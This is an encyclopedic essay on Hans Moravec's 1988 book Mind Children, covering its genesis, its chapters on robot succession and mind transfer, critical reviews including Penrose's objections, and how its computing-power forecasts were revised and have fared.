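# Hans Moravec's Mind Children (1988): its argument and its reception

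## How the book came to be written and what its six chapters say

*Mind Children: The Future of Robot and Human Intelligence* is a short work of popular science and speculation by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Harvard University Press published it in October 1988, and translations into six languages followed. Moravec argues that machines will match human beings within about fifty years, and will then improve themselves so far beyond us that they, rather than living organisms, will carry civilisation forward. He asks readers to welcome this because the machines will be our offspring, products of our minds instead of our genes.

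Moravec calls such machines "mind children" and the world they will run "postbiological." "Human equivalence" is the point at which a machine matches a person, though he sometimes uses the term to mean having as much computing power as a brain and sometimes to mean being able to do what a person does. He foresees a succession, in which machines replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. He forecasts when it will come, and he also claims that nobody can stop it and that it is good, neither of which follows from the forecast.

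### Twelve years of drafts

Moravec was born in Austria in 1948 and grew up in Montreal. According to his *Biography*, he built his first robot at ten from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor. From 1971 to 1980 he worked at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. One of his two doctoral advisers was John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". Moravec's thesis machine was the Stanford Cart, a wheeled platform with a television camera, which a large computer steered by remote control. By 1979 it could cross a cluttered room three times out of four, but it took five hours to travel ninety feet. In 1980 he moved to Carnegie Mellon, where he ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory for the next twenty-five years.

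The slowness of machine vision made Moravec think about how much computing a brain does. His first long answer was an essay, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*. The surviving text is dated 12 May 1976, though he listed it under May 1975 in his publications. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, the eye handles about ten images a second, and Moravec assumed the visual cortex was deep enough to perform a thousand simple operations on each image. That makes 10,000 operations a second on million-pixel pictures. The PDP-10, then the standard computer of AI research, needed 160 seconds for one such operation. By this estimate the machine was 1.6 million times too slow, a figure he cut to 100,000 to allow for shortcuts available to a general-purpose computer.

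Moravec also wanted a measure of computing power that would fit both brains and computers, and he based it on information theory. By this measure a rock computes almost nothing, because anybody can predict its next state. If a system can pass into any of N next states, the i-th with probability pᵢ and after an expected time tᵢ, its computing power in bits per second is the sum of −pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / tᵢ over all N states. This simplifies to log₂ N / t when all the states are equally likely and take the same time. A PDP-10 executes one of 2⁵ instructions each microsecond, on one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations, so its computing power is at most 27 million bits per second. Moravec kept the idea for the book. In a passage that biblio-excerptise's *Mind Children* reproduces, he explains it with a children's story, in which the listener learns almost nothing from hearing that a cat has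 fur and claws but rather more from hearing that it has a hat and a gun.

McCarthy was not persuaded. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the ideas then current in AI would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times faster, and he thought that existing computers, programmed well enough, might already do it. He did allow that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase. His sharpest point used Moravec's own figures, by which a PDP-10 could completely process one picture in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If speed were all that was missing, he could run the brute-force solution slowly and show it working, but the laboratory had no such result. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled McCarthy's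 view as the orthodoxy of the time: the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. The two men never settled the disagreement, and the forecast in *Mind Children* still relies on the position Moravec took in 1976.

Moravec had written down the rest of the book's argument by September 1977. He added a last section to *Intelligent Machines* (1977) on what would follow. He argued that machines only as clever as people would still be cheaper to make and keep, could work in deep oceans and open space, and could take over the job of redesigning themselves. Societies compete, he reasoned, and the one that expands fastest comes to dominate. Communities with more machines would therefore outgrow communities with more people, in which the humans would become "a parasitic drag", and the ratio of people to machines would approach zero. He called the machines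 "progeny of our minds". *Intelligent Machines* also includes the surgical transfer of a human mind into a computer, the merging of memories, and the closing picture of a single mind spreading out from the solar system. Moravec reused some of the wording a decade later.

Moravec originally expected the first machines that think as well as humans to arrive in about ten years, around 1987. By the time the book came out in 1988, that date had passed, and he had moved his prediction decades later without changing his conclusions. This suggests that the conclusions never depended much on the timetable.

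The argument first reached a wider public in February 1979, when the science fiction magazine *Analog* printed *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a reworking of the same material. In the 1980s Moravec added robotics to the argument. In his 1985 article *Robots That Rove*, he proposed that intelligence follows from mobility, in both animals and machines, and that a robot that has to move around in the world is the most likely route to common sense. This proposal became the starting point of the book's first chapter.

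### The referee's letter

Harvard sent the manuscript to McCarthy. His reply to the editor Howard Boyer, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), survives in a computer file dated 31 December 1986. He advised publication, mainly because the book "has a large number of ideas that many readers will find interesting". He found some of the ideas convincing and others not, and expected that most readers would too.

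His complaints are more useful than his praise. He preferred the later chapters to the earlier ones, and found the history of computers and the projections of their speed dull and already familiar (in his working notes, "though not inaccurate"). He thought many of the ideas for building computers at the scale of molecules involved wishful thinking, which Moravec did not admit often enough. References were missing, and the material on skyhooks, long orbiting cables for lifting cargo into space, had little to do with the rest. Moravec also had some complexity theory wrong, including the difficulty of multiplying matrices. He suggested that Moravec perhaps enlarge the chapter "What am I?", on whether a copied mind is still the same person. In the printed book that discussion is part of the fourth chapter. It is odd that he accepted the hardware argument as well-known material, since he had disputed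 it ten years earlier. He may have agreed with the projections of computer speed but still doubted what the extra speed would achieve.

Three pieces that Moravec published in February 1988, eight months before the book, were probably once part of its manuscript. They appeared in a science fiction anthology under the title *Harvard Doesn't Publish Science Fiction* (1988), and dealt with superdense computers, with time and alternative worlds, and with what he called the harmonies of the sphere. The title reads like a joke about Harvard rejecting them. The dates also fit, since Moravec's own list of *Publications* has drafts of the second and third pieces in July 1986, some months before McCarthy's letter. In one section of the anthology text, which Hanson (2000) quoted on a mailing list, Moravec argues that an immortal being must keep changing in directions it did not choose, and a version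 of that thought is in *Mind Children*. But Moravec's list does not confirm that the pieces came from the manuscript, and he may have written them alongside it.

### The prologue and "Mind in Motion"

The prologue presents the succession of humans by machines as a family story. The children of our minds will work for us for a time and then seek their own fortunes, while we, the aged parents, "silently fade away", a phrase from the book's first page that Kenyon College's *Artificial Life* quotes at its opening. Moravec borrowed the biological idea behind this, genetic takeover, from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed that the first living things were clay crystals, eventually displaced by the carbon compounds they used as helpers. Moravec thinks culture now has the same relation to our genes as those compounds had to the clay. Culture still needs human bodies to carry it, but machines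 take over more of that role every year. When they can maintain, copy and improve themselves, the takeover will be complete and "our DNA will find itself out of a job", as organism.earth quotes the book. Moravec also objects that biology preserves a dead person's genes in their relatives but loses most of what the person learned.

The first chapter, "Mind in Motion", is about robots and contains the observation now called Moravec's paradox. Programmers had got computers to do as well as adults on intelligence tests and at checkers, but could not give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Leithauser (1989), reviewing the book for *The New Yorker* in *No Loyalty to DNA*, wrote that it is easier to teach a robot to play chess like an expert than to move the pieces.

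Moravec explains this by evolution. Natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for about a billion years, and these skills depend on large, old parts of the brain whose workings we never notice. Abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old. He calls it "the thinnest veneer of human thought", effective only because of the unconscious skill underneath. Reasoning feels hard because we haven't evolved to do it as well as we walk, so how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine.

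This explanation fits the failures of 1980s robotics well, though Moravec inferred it from those failures and did not test it separately. He uses it to argue that research should start with perception and movement and build up in roughly the order that evolution did. Some of his evidence comes from zoology. Clams and octopuses share an ancestor, but clams settled in one place and stayed simple, while octopuses kept moving and evolved large brains and good eyes. McCarthy had replied to this type of argument in 1976, when writing about neural nets. He noted that animals had to evolve and that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution", which means engineers can use designs that could not have evolved.

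*After Life* (1989), Moravec's shortened adaptation of the book, lays out the plan in concrete terms. A first general-purpose robot, around the year 2000, would have five wheels on telescoping legs for climbing stairs, a three-fingered hand, and enough vision to find an object in a cluttered scene. Next it needs to learn, and Moravec proposes a single mechanism for this. Any part of the robot's software can send one of two messages, success or trouble, which he calls "pleasure" and "pain" in the book. Pleasure makes the robot more likely to continue what it is doing, and pain interrupts it. Another program keeps a statistical catalogue of the circumstances (time, place and activity) that preceded each message. When similar circumstances recur, a recogniser sends a weaker message of the same kind in advance.

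Those warnings go into the catalogue too, so the robot learns to avoid the step before the accident, and then the step before that. If the warnings don't weaken enough as the chain grows, the robot develops a phobia. The same problem with pleasure signals produces an addiction. An owner could train the robot by saying "good" and "bad", once someone had wired those words to the two signals.

Moravec derives boredom from the same mechanism. He describes a robot that is on its way to fetch a cup when it meets a closed door it cannot open. It says "knock knock" until someone lets it in, and if no one does, it never stops. Some wasps get stuck in a similar way. A wasp that has dragged a caterpillar to her burrow puts it down, opens the entrance and goes back for the prey. If an experimenter has meanwhile moved the caterpillar a little way off, she fetches it and opens the already open burrow again.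 She does this every time the caterpillar is moved, until either she or the experimenter is exhausted. To prevent such loops, Moravec adds a module that notices repetition and sends a weak pain signal each time, so that the robot gradually stops knocking and does something else.

Amol Mali, a reader whose 1995 comments appear beside the excerpt at biblio-excerptise, objected that boredom would also suppress useful repetition. A robot meant to wake a sleeper should keep knocking, as an alarm clock keeps ringing. To overcome this, the wake-up program could send a pleasure signal strong enough to outweigh the boredom. But someone would then have to set the signal strengths, and on Moravec's account a robot's whole character depends on them. For example, a big, dangerous machine that gets a pain signal whenever it detects a person nearby will be shy of people. Leithauser complained that Moravec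 soon drops the quotation marks around "pleasure" and "pain" and writes as if robots felt both.

The last additions are a simulator of the world, which Moravec expected by about 2020, and reasoning programs bought from the rest of the AI industry around 2030. With the simulator connected to the pleasure and pain signals, an idle robot could imagine falling down a staircase and afterwards avoid the real one. Moravec sees the beginnings of awareness here. He also argues that if the simulator includes a rough model of other minds, and a module sends a trouble signal whenever that model shows distress, the robot will learn to act kindly. This is a real proposal for how mind children might come to treat us well, but it requires someone to install the module, in an industry where, as he says, a slow product loses "the battle for economic survival" to a swifter one.

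### From "Powering Up" to "Breakout"

The second chapter, "Powering Up", is the history of computing that McCarthy found boring. It runs from Herman Hollerith's punched-card tabulator to the supercomputers of the 1980s and describes a trillionfold rise since 1900 in the computation a dollar buys. Moravec puts human equivalence at ten trillion operations per second. He extends the trend to forecast that supercomputers will reach this level by about 2010 and personal computers by 2030.

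In "Symbiosis" Moravec turns to the years in between, when people and computers work as partners. The main invention is a pair of "magic glasses", a headset that tracks the wearer's movements and fills their view with computer images, so that they seem to stand inside a simulated place or see through the eyes of a distant robot. The wearer could stay at home and send the robot on a dangerous holiday. The chapter is the mildest in the book, and it helps the argument by making the succession look like a series of conveniences that people choose one at a time.

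The partnership ends in the fourth chapter, "Grandfather Clause", because machines can do every job better and more cheaply, leaving human labour no place in the economy. A grandfather clause is a legal exemption for people who were there before a new rule came in, and Moravec looks for one for us. To show how far robots might depart from the human body, he describes the bush robot, an idea he had first written up in 1980. Its stem splits repeatedly into smaller branches, ending in about a trillion microscopic fingers that could handle matter almost grain by grain. (NASA later paid for two years of study of the design.) The exemption he proposes is mind transfer, in which a robot surgeon moves a person's mind into a computer. He defends it with the view he calls pattern identity, that a person is the pattern of their mind and not the stuff it runs on. He then extends this view to resurrection.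 An immense simulator might reconstruct the past down to its inhabitants, who would be as real as we are, and visitors could enter through the magic glasses.

"Wildlife" is about programs that copy themselves, beginning with computer viruses, which Moravec treats as the first animals of a new habitat. Such programs can arise without anyone intending them. According to a reader's account of the book on LibraryThing, he describes how a spontaneous error in one piece of data spread through the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, in 1972 and brought the network down, much as a mutation might. He expects digital wildlife eventually to reproduce sexually, since sex is the best way to produce enough variety to fill the available niches. Mind children will therefore still be subject to natural selection, even though they are not biological. They will have parasites and rivals, and a mind that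 hopes to live for ever will have to keep adapting from within.

The last chapter, "Breakout", centres on a story about the Game of Life, John Conway's mathematical game in which cells on a grid switch on and off by a simple rule. In an enormous run of the game, patterns evolve into intelligent creatures. They study the physics of their grid, work out that their universe is a program, and attract the attention of the man running it. With his help they copy themselves into his world. The pattern-identity view makes this an escape and not just a transmission of data. If a person is a pattern, a simulated person is already real and has something to gain by getting out, and our own universe might also have an outside.

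At the end of the book, Moravec takes up Richard Dawkins's image of evolution as a blind watchmaker. He writes that we have acquired partial sight and "can, if we choose", guide the watchmaker's hand, and says he has argued for the goal of nudging it towards still better vision. This is hard to reconcile with the prologue, where a tide of cultural change sweeps the human race away without anyone choosing it. There is little point in arguing for a succession that will happen anyway, and if it is instead a goal, people could decline it.

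The appendices give the technical details of the comparison between the retina and computer vision, the measure of computing power that goes back to the 1976 essay, and the limits of what any machine could compute.

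## The case for robots as successors and what reviewers answered, 1988–1990

Moravec starts his case for succession with a history of information. Human DNA holds about a billion bits, which evolution found by blind trial over at least three billion years. Learning is faster because an animal can try something new without growing a new body each time. Language let people pass their discoveries on, and foresight let them reject a bad idea without acting on it. By 1989 Moravec thought technical societies were rediscovering in years what biology had taken millions of years to find. Every step took knowledge further from the genes, and the takeover he predicts in the prologue would be the next step.

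He had given a talk on this theme at the first Artificial Life conference in 1987, as the web page *A. G. Cairns-Smith* records, and he published it as *Human Culture* (1989). In a later essay, *The Universal Robot*, he argued more practically that our minds evolved to hold the skills and memories of a stone-age life. We have kept up with ten thousand years of added complexity by dividing labour, writing things down, going to school and, lately, letting machines do some of our thinking. As a result, he argued, more and more of the activity we depend on happens outside our bodies and minds.

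Moravec's history of information is hard to dispute as a description, but it doesn't show that culture can go on without people. A library has no effect until somebody reads it, so machines would have to understand and extend what people have written. Moravec's case that they will depends on his forecast that machines will reach human equivalence.

The journalist M. Mitchell Waldrop, who reviewed the book for *The New York Times* in *The Souls of the New Machines* (1989), argued that machines would also have to be conscious in the sense that we are to be our heirs. He complained that Moravec called consciousness "emergent" in complex systems but did little to justify the claim. Waldrop was sympathetic to Moravec's position, since he too believed that thought is a very complex form of information processing. His complaint matters because machines that felt nothing might still look after our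 libraries and add to our science, but they could not enjoy what they inherited.

### Why people could not keep up

According to Waldrop, Moravec argues that economic competition will force nations to develop robots as fast as they can. Noel Perrin, who taught at Dartmouth College, found some support for this in Japan. His *Washington Post* review, *Anything We Can Do They Can Do Better* (1988), covered *Mind Children* alongside Frederik Schodt's sober account of Japanese robotics. Fanuc ran a factory at night with nobody in it. The construction company Kajima had a robot that could do the work of three plasterers, and semiconductor makers were replacing workers with robots partly because people shed hair and skin.

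These cases show why one firm after another buys robots, but they are weaker evidence about whether anybody could stop. A country that holds back alone will probably fall behind, but several countries might agree to hold back together, and Moravec would need a further argument to rule that out. Waldrop found not the slightest doubt in the book that what can be done will be done. He also thought Moravec had hardly mentioned one of the strongest pressures, military needs, which had always driven much of the research on computers and robots. The first near-human machines might well be robot soldiers and fighter planes. If so, the succession becomes more likely but much less attractive.

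Moravec rejects genetic engineering as a way for people to keep level with robots. Engineers might design successive generations with better brains and bodies fit for space, but these humans would still be made of protein, which is stable only in a narrow range of temperature and pressure and is easily damaged by radiation. Their neurons would still switch less than a thousand times a second, while electronic components already switched billions of times. Moravec expects robots to use any material that suits the job, including living tissue. A genetically engineered superhuman would therefore be a "second-rate kind of robot" that could be built only by the one method DNA allows.

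Protein's weakness matters mainly away from Earth, but slow neurons would be a handicap anywhere. If machines reach human equivalence and keep improving, it is hard to see how better genes alone would let people keep up. Perrin treated this as proof that resistance would be useless, but it proves only that people who compete with such machines will lose, not that people have to build them.

### Whether people should want it

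Moravec wants his readers to take a parent's pride in the machines when they call themselves our descendants. Waldrop thought the book faltered here. He found very little in it on humanlike robots' effect on employment, and less on their effect on people's sense of purpose and dignity. He allowed that Moravec might be right that such doubts would make no difference in the long run, but he thought the book came "perilously close" to the gee-whiz writing that gives technological optimism a bad name. Waldrop was nonetheless an admirer, who believed the vision deserved serious thought and a better presentation.

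Waldrop was asking two questions, whether the succession will happen and whether it should, and the book often uses its answer to the first as its answer to both. To show that the succession should happen, Moravec needs a reason that would still hold if people were free to refuse it. His main attempt is the comparison with parenthood, which is somewhat persuasive, since most parents hope that their children will surpass them and few see this as a defeat. But parents can usually assume that their children have feelings, whereas Waldrop wanted Moravec to argue that the robots would have them. The builders of mind children would also be choosing for everybody, not just for their own families as parents do.

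Moravec made another argument in an earlier essay, *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986). He argued that even an immortal being must keep changing, so it could preserve only the limited continuity that genes and culture already give us. Since change is inevitable, we should "embrace rather than retard it", and so improve our odds of survival, meet interesting surprises sooner and be readier for rivals. The drawback is that our present nature wears away faster. He moves from what must happen to what we ought to welcome, and the benefits he lists go to whatever we eventually become. Someone who cares about the people alive now could accept every premise and still want to go slowly.

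Roger Penrose, the Oxford mathematical physicist, was alarmed by Moravec's calm. Discussing the chapter on digital wildlife in *The New York Review of Books* (1990), he wrote that natural selection in living things is ruthless but stable after thousands of millions of years. He found it almost inconceivable that anyone could trust a new version of it running inside computers.

### The robot surgeon

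Moravec wanted to take part in this future, and he proposed mind transfer as the way to do it. He wrote that a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to superintelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby talk.

The patient lies in an operating room, fully conscious, with the skull anaesthetised. A robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand on the surface of the brain. Instruments in the hand scan the first few millimetres, map their chemistry and pick up the pulses passing between neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a thorough knowledge of how brains are built to write a program that models the top layer of tissue, then starts it on a nearby computer. The program receives the same inputs as the tissue. A screen shows any differences between their outputs, and the surgeon adjusts the program until almost none remain.

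Then the patient gets a button. While the patient holds it down, electrodes override the neurons around the layer and feed them the program's output, so that the simulation stands in for the tissue. The patient presses and releases it a few times and should feel no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts away the idle tissue and moves a fraction of a millimetre deeper. In the end the skull is empty. The surgeon lifts out the hand, the abandoned body dies, and after a moment of quiet and dark the patient opens their eyes in a new body. (In the 1986 version the surgeon works through clumps of about a hundred neurons, with tiny relays in place of the electrodes.)

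Moravec also offers a slower route for anyone who finds this too violent. It uses the corpus callosum, the thick cable of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Surgeons had cut it to treat some kinds of epilepsy, and their patients seemed hardly affected, though careful tests found oddities. A patient who read the word "brush" could pick out a brush with the right hand but not with the left, and sometimes the right hand reached across to help. Moravec concludes that each half can work alone and that the cable carries messages between them. He proposes connecting a computer to the cable. The computer first passes the traffic along and learns from it, then adds messages of its own. As the brain fades with age, the computer takes over the lost functions, until the whole mind is in the machine.

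An even gentler method, which Leithauser also found in the book, uses a device worn for years to record a person's life. In the 1986 essay, the device learns to imitate its owner well enough to fool friends on the telephone, and moves into a mechanical body when the owner dies. This is by far the weakest proposal, because imitating someone convincingly over the telephone doesn't make the device that person.

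Moravec argues that such a machine would be the patient, not just a copy who believes it is, because a person is a pattern and a process. He dismisses the rest as "mere jelly" and points out that our bodies replace their atoms throughout life anyway. He calls this view pattern identity and contrasts it with "body identity", the sceptical view that a person is a particular body made of particular stuff, so even a sincere copy is an impostor.

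Moravec tests the two views on a matter transmitter, a machine that takes a traveller apart atom by atom and sends instructions for building a duplicate elsewhere. On the body-identity view the machine kills the traveller, while on the pattern-identity view the traveller survives in a body made of different matter. If two receivers pick up the signal, the pattern-identity view holds that both duplicates are the traveller. Moravec compares this to the sentence "I am not jelly", which remains one message no matter how many books it is printed in. Changing it to "I am not peanut butter" would create a second message.

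Two copies of a person soon differ, because people change as they live. Moravec holds that if somebody kills one copy the instant it arrives, nothing is lost, because the other can still do everything that copy might have done. After a year of separate lives, the same act is the murder of a unique human being. He can draw no sharp line between the two cases. He says that anyone with a recent backup who still fears death has an "evolutionary hangover" from the days when each person had only one copy.

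I find the comparison with a message less persuasive than the rest, because a message has no point of view. A traveller who is about to die may not be consoled to hear that their pattern is safe next door, and Moravec calls that reaction a mistake without quite showing that it is one. Pattern identity also implies only that people survive if the process that makes them who they are survives, which leaves open whether a computer program can be that process.

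### Penrose and the test button

Penrose found the operation horrific. He wrote that many parts of the cortex work in subtle ways, and that a volunteer might well not notice when the surgeon had disabled a small part. As the surgeon removed more, less of the person would be left to notice anything, and awareness would fade out whatever the computer went on to achieve.

The button can't answer this worry, though that seems to be its purpose. If the simulation is perfect, the rest of the brain, including the parts that form judgements and control speech, receives the same signals whether or not the patient presses the button. The patient will then report no difference even if some awareness has gone, so the report is no evidence either way. If the simulation is slightly wrong, the patient may still miss the error, since Moravec's own example of the corpus callosum shows how much a surgeon can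 cut without the patient noticing. Each press also compares only one layer with its replacement, so small losses could add up. No press compares the finished machine with the original brain, most of which the surgeon has thrown away by then.

A defender of Moravec could reply that Penrose's picture is very strange, because halfway through the operation a lucid patient would sincerely describe vivid experiences and be largely wrong about having them. I think this does count against Penrose, since it is a reason to doubt that awareness could fade in that way, but the patient could have thought of it without the button.

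How much the operation can prove depends on what minds are, and Penrose set out three positions on that question. According to strong AI, all thought is computation, and any sufficiently elaborate computation produces awareness, even one performed by cogs and wheels. The philosopher John Searle held that a computer could in principle simulate a brain, and control a robot just as a person would, without being aware of anything. Penrose himself had argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that conscious thinking involves physical processes that no computation can reproduce, so even the simulation would fail.

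On Penrose's view, the surgeon should run into trouble because the program's outputs would sooner or later fail to match the tissue's, whereas on Searle's they could match perfectly while the patient disappeared. A contributor to the Usenet group sci.nanotech who signed as JoSH noticed much the same contrast within days. As a "candidate uploader", JoSH could tolerate Penrose's position because it was a testable hypothesis that building intelligent machines would disprove, but dismissed Searle's as a rationalisation. Alan Lovejoy, replying in the group on 25 January 1990, objected that JoSH had dismissed Searle too quickly. We can test behaviour, he wrote, but nobody can test for consciousness or even define it, so builders could leave it out and never know.

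The three positions also lead to different outcomes. Penrose conceded that if strong AI is right, people will eventually have to face something like Moravec's future, though perhaps not in forty years. If his own view is right, computers will never truly understand anything and people will stay in charge. He called the third case dismal, in which Searle is right but the engineers believe in strong AI. Machines would then take over, people would give up their bodies to join them, and no one on the planet would be conscious.

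Penrose complained that Moravec never told his readers that strong AI was controversial. He could forgive Moravec for not knowing about the noncomputational alternative, but Searle had been arguing his case for years. The charge seems fair to me. Waldrop and Leithauser had made similar ones, though Leithauser thought that most experts probably agreed with Moravec. Searle's position was also easy to caricature. In a 1990 letter to *The New York Review of Books*, he denied ever saying that a computer couldn't be conscious because it was made of transistors. He held that brains cause consciousness, and that anything else that caused it would need the relevant causal powers. Moravec answered him in *Letter from Hans Moravec* (1999). Searle had imagined a man who produces Chinese conversation by following rules, without understanding a word of it. Moravec argued that the understanding lay in the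 changing pattern of symbols, not in the man.

Some of Penrose's objections apply even if strong AI is true. Moravec suggests that the sensory and motor parts of the brain may do a million times as much computing as the conscious part. Penrose asked why that tiny part should be aware when the rest is not. Presumably the kind of computation matters, not just the amount, but then Moravec has to say which kind. Penrose also disliked the term "human equivalence". Moravec had rated the robots of the day as equal to spiders, and Penrose said he would like to see one of that size spin a web. A general-purpose computer that could do everything a spider does would have to be vastly better than a spider in other ways.

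Penrose was harshest about bringing back the dead. Moravec proposes that future computers could work out the past by running the equations of physics backwards, much as astronomers calculate where a planet used to be. Penrose called this a total misconception, because no increase in computer power would make it possible and nobody could measure the present accurately enough. In the passage that Leithauser quotes, Moravec describes a more modest simulator, which makes random choices and produces various plausible histories. This avoids Penrose's objection, but even if the people in such a history were as real as Moravec says, nobody could tell which of them, if any, had ever lived.

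Penrose mainly complained that Moravec did not mark where established science stopped and speculation began. In 1986 McCarthy had warned Harvard about wishful thinking, and Penrose found many examples, including a "doomsday computer" that works by destroying enormous numbers of universes. He would have accepted all of this as science fiction, which he thought could be useful to science. In a summary of his own book, *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose (1990) claimed to have met the same standard by always warning readers when his views were unconventional.

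### Moravec's reply

Moravec wrote an *Open Letter to Roger Penrose* in February 1990, which a library association printed as *Letter from Moravec to Penrose* (1992). The text is now hard to find, so for his side of the quarrel this report relies on *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (1995), his review of Penrose's next book, *Shadows of the Mind*.

Penrose had based his case on Gödel's theorem. For any system that certifies mathematical proofs, a logician can construct a statement that amounts to "this system cannot certify this statement". If the system never makes mistakes, it can't certify the statement, which is therefore true. People can see this, Penrose argued, so their understanding goes beyond the system's. He dramatised the point in a dialogue in which a robot breaks down when it learns of such a statement about its own society.

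Moravec continued the dialogue. In his continuation, the robot has only been pretending to break down, and it explains that it can easily accept the statement by using a proof system separate from its society's. Then it gives Penrose a statement in return: "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." The robot can see that this is true, but Penrose can't believe it without being wrong. When Penrose protests that this is just the old liar paradox, the robot answers that he has never read the statement about robots, because the program behind it is too long for him to read in a lifetime.

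The joke has a serious point, since if such sentences show a limit in machines, they seem to show one in people too. But Moravec was defending the claim that computers can think as well as mathematicians do, and he did not address the case of the patient whose awareness fades. The robot also boasts of a model of Penrose, taken from scans of his brain, that predicts his replies, which assumes what Penrose denied. The two men spoke at the same NASA event that September. In *Stanley Kubrick's A.I. film and my Mind Children book*, Moravec remembers "playing the patsy" there to a director who had liked Penrose's book.

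### Takeover or symbiosis

Leithauser supposed, for the sake of argument, that mind transfer worked, and asked what it would do to us. He wondered whether a human being who cannot die is still a human being, and suggested that on the day man makes himself immortal "he makes himself extinct". He also feared for art, arguing that we can enjoy *Gilgamesh* or *Hamlet* centuries later because we share their authors' helplessness before death. Immortals might make extraordinary art, he thought, but much of what we now revere would lose something for them.

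Moravec hardly disagrees on the facts. In his account, people who transfer their minds into machines speed themselves up a thousandfold and then have to rewrite their sense of boredom to endure it. They enlarge their memories, make copies of themselves and merge with one another. Moravec writes that each will eventually remember mostly other people's experiences, and that life, death and identity will lose their present meaning. Mind transfer gets a person into the postbiological world, but by his own account they don't remain a distinct person for long.

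The first two reviewers disagreed about whether Moravec's robots would take over. In September 1988 *Kirkus Reviews* wrote that they "won't take over", because Moravec "opts for symbiosis", with robot proxies, computer glasses and some sort of immortality through copied minds. A month later Perrin, who guessed that this was the most lurid book Harvard University Press had ever published, read it as predicting that robots would take over the Earth and then the universe.

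Perrin was closer to the text. "Symbiosis" is the title of the third chapter, and the partnership it describes ends in the fourth. Perrin left out mind transfer, though, and "take over" suggests conquest, while Moravec describes something more like inheritance. The *Kirkus* reviewer was right that people have a way to join in. But in the 1986 essay Moravec had already written that it makes "no ultimate difference" whether our machines carry on alone or in partnership with transcriptions of ourselves. If both survive long enough, he expected the results to be indistinguishable.

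## The forecast of human-level machines, its revision in Robot and its record

Moravec tried to work out when mind children could be built. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because he could compare it directly with his own programs. As in his 1976 essay, he assumed that the eye handles about ten images a second, each made up of a million points. The retina detects edges and movement at each point, and a robot vision program needs about a hundred instructions for each detection. Matching a retina therefore takes a billion operations a second (1,000,000 × 10 × 100). At the time only a leading supercomputer such as the Cray 2 could manage that. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec estimated that matching a whole brain would take ten thousand Crays, or ten trillion operations a second.

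The factor of ten thousand is the shakiest step. In 2004 Moravec recalled that he had got it by counting neurons. The retina has about 100 million neurons, so the factor implies that the brain has a trillion, which is at the top of the usual range. Ten years after the book, he put the brain at 100 billion neurons. With that figure, the same method makes the brain only a thousand times the retina and lowers the estimate of its computing power from ten trillion operations per second to one trillion.

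Moravec also needed to know the price of computation. According to 虎嗅网's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview he gave that year, he spent months in libraries finding out how much computation a dollar had bought over the previous century. He began with clerks using pen and paper and went on through mechanical calculators and vacuum tubes to silicon chips. Computation per dollar climbs steadily on a logarithmic chart. If the trend continued, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would reach ten trillion operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030.

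For both dates to hold, the price has to fall ten-thousandfold in about twenty years, or halve every eighteen months. In *The Universal Robot* Moravec gave a slower long-run rate, a thousandfold every twenty years, at which the computer of 2030 would cost $10,000. This may be why he later misremembered the forecast. In both his 2004 note and the preface to his next book, he wrote that the 1988 prediction was for a $10,000 computer, and in the note he dated it to "about 2020 or 2030".

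### *Robot* and its reviewers

Moravec first wrote the sequel as *Mind Age: Transcendence Through Robots* for Bantam, which cancelled it. Tom Easton, the book columnist of *Analog*, had to shelve the review he had already written. In *Moravec's Mind Age*, Easton (1997) described the book as an updated *Mind Children* with much more about economics. Its last chapter answered objections to machine intelligence in the form Alan Turing had used in 1950, including the objection that computers can't have extrasensory perception. Easton sided with Moravec but thought both camps held their beliefs almost religiously. Oxford University Press published the reworked book in November 1998, dated 1999, as *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*.

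In *Robot*, Moravec changed how he scaled his estimate from the retina to the whole brain. He compared their sizes instead of counting neurons, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, and from this Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimates its computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion operations per second. *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 summary of the book, compares weights instead. The retina's processing circuitry weighs 0.02 grams and the brain 1,500 grams, a ratio of 75,000, which Moravec rounds up.

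Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain had risen tenfold, but his forecast date hardly changed. Computer power at a given price had doubled every eighteen months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s, so he still expected a $1,000 machine to be powerful enough by about 2030. He expected robots with human intellect by 2040, the same date he had given in a 1995 *Wired* interview excerpted by Elon University.

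Moravec also had a new explanation for why robotics had been disappointing. From about 1960 to 1990, the computers that AI researchers used became far cheaper and smaller but stayed at roughly 1 MIPS. After 1990 their speed rose rapidly, and robots began to do things that had been hopeless before. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon van, Navlab V, crossed the United States, driving itself more than 95 per cent of the time with a 25-MIPS laptop.

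Moravec predicted four generations of "universal robots", machines that an owner could program for almost any job. The speeds below come from his 1999 summary and the dates from *The Universal Robot*. He kept the first and last of these dates in *Robot*.

| Generation | Comparable animal | Speed in MIPS | What is new | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lizard | 5,000 | Simple chores, with no learning | 2000–2010 |
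| Second | Mouse | 100,000 | Learning from success and failure | 2010–2020 |
| Third | Monkey | 5 million | Rehearsing tasks in a simulated world | 2020–2030 |
| Fourth | Human | 100 million | Abstract reasoning | 2030–2040 |

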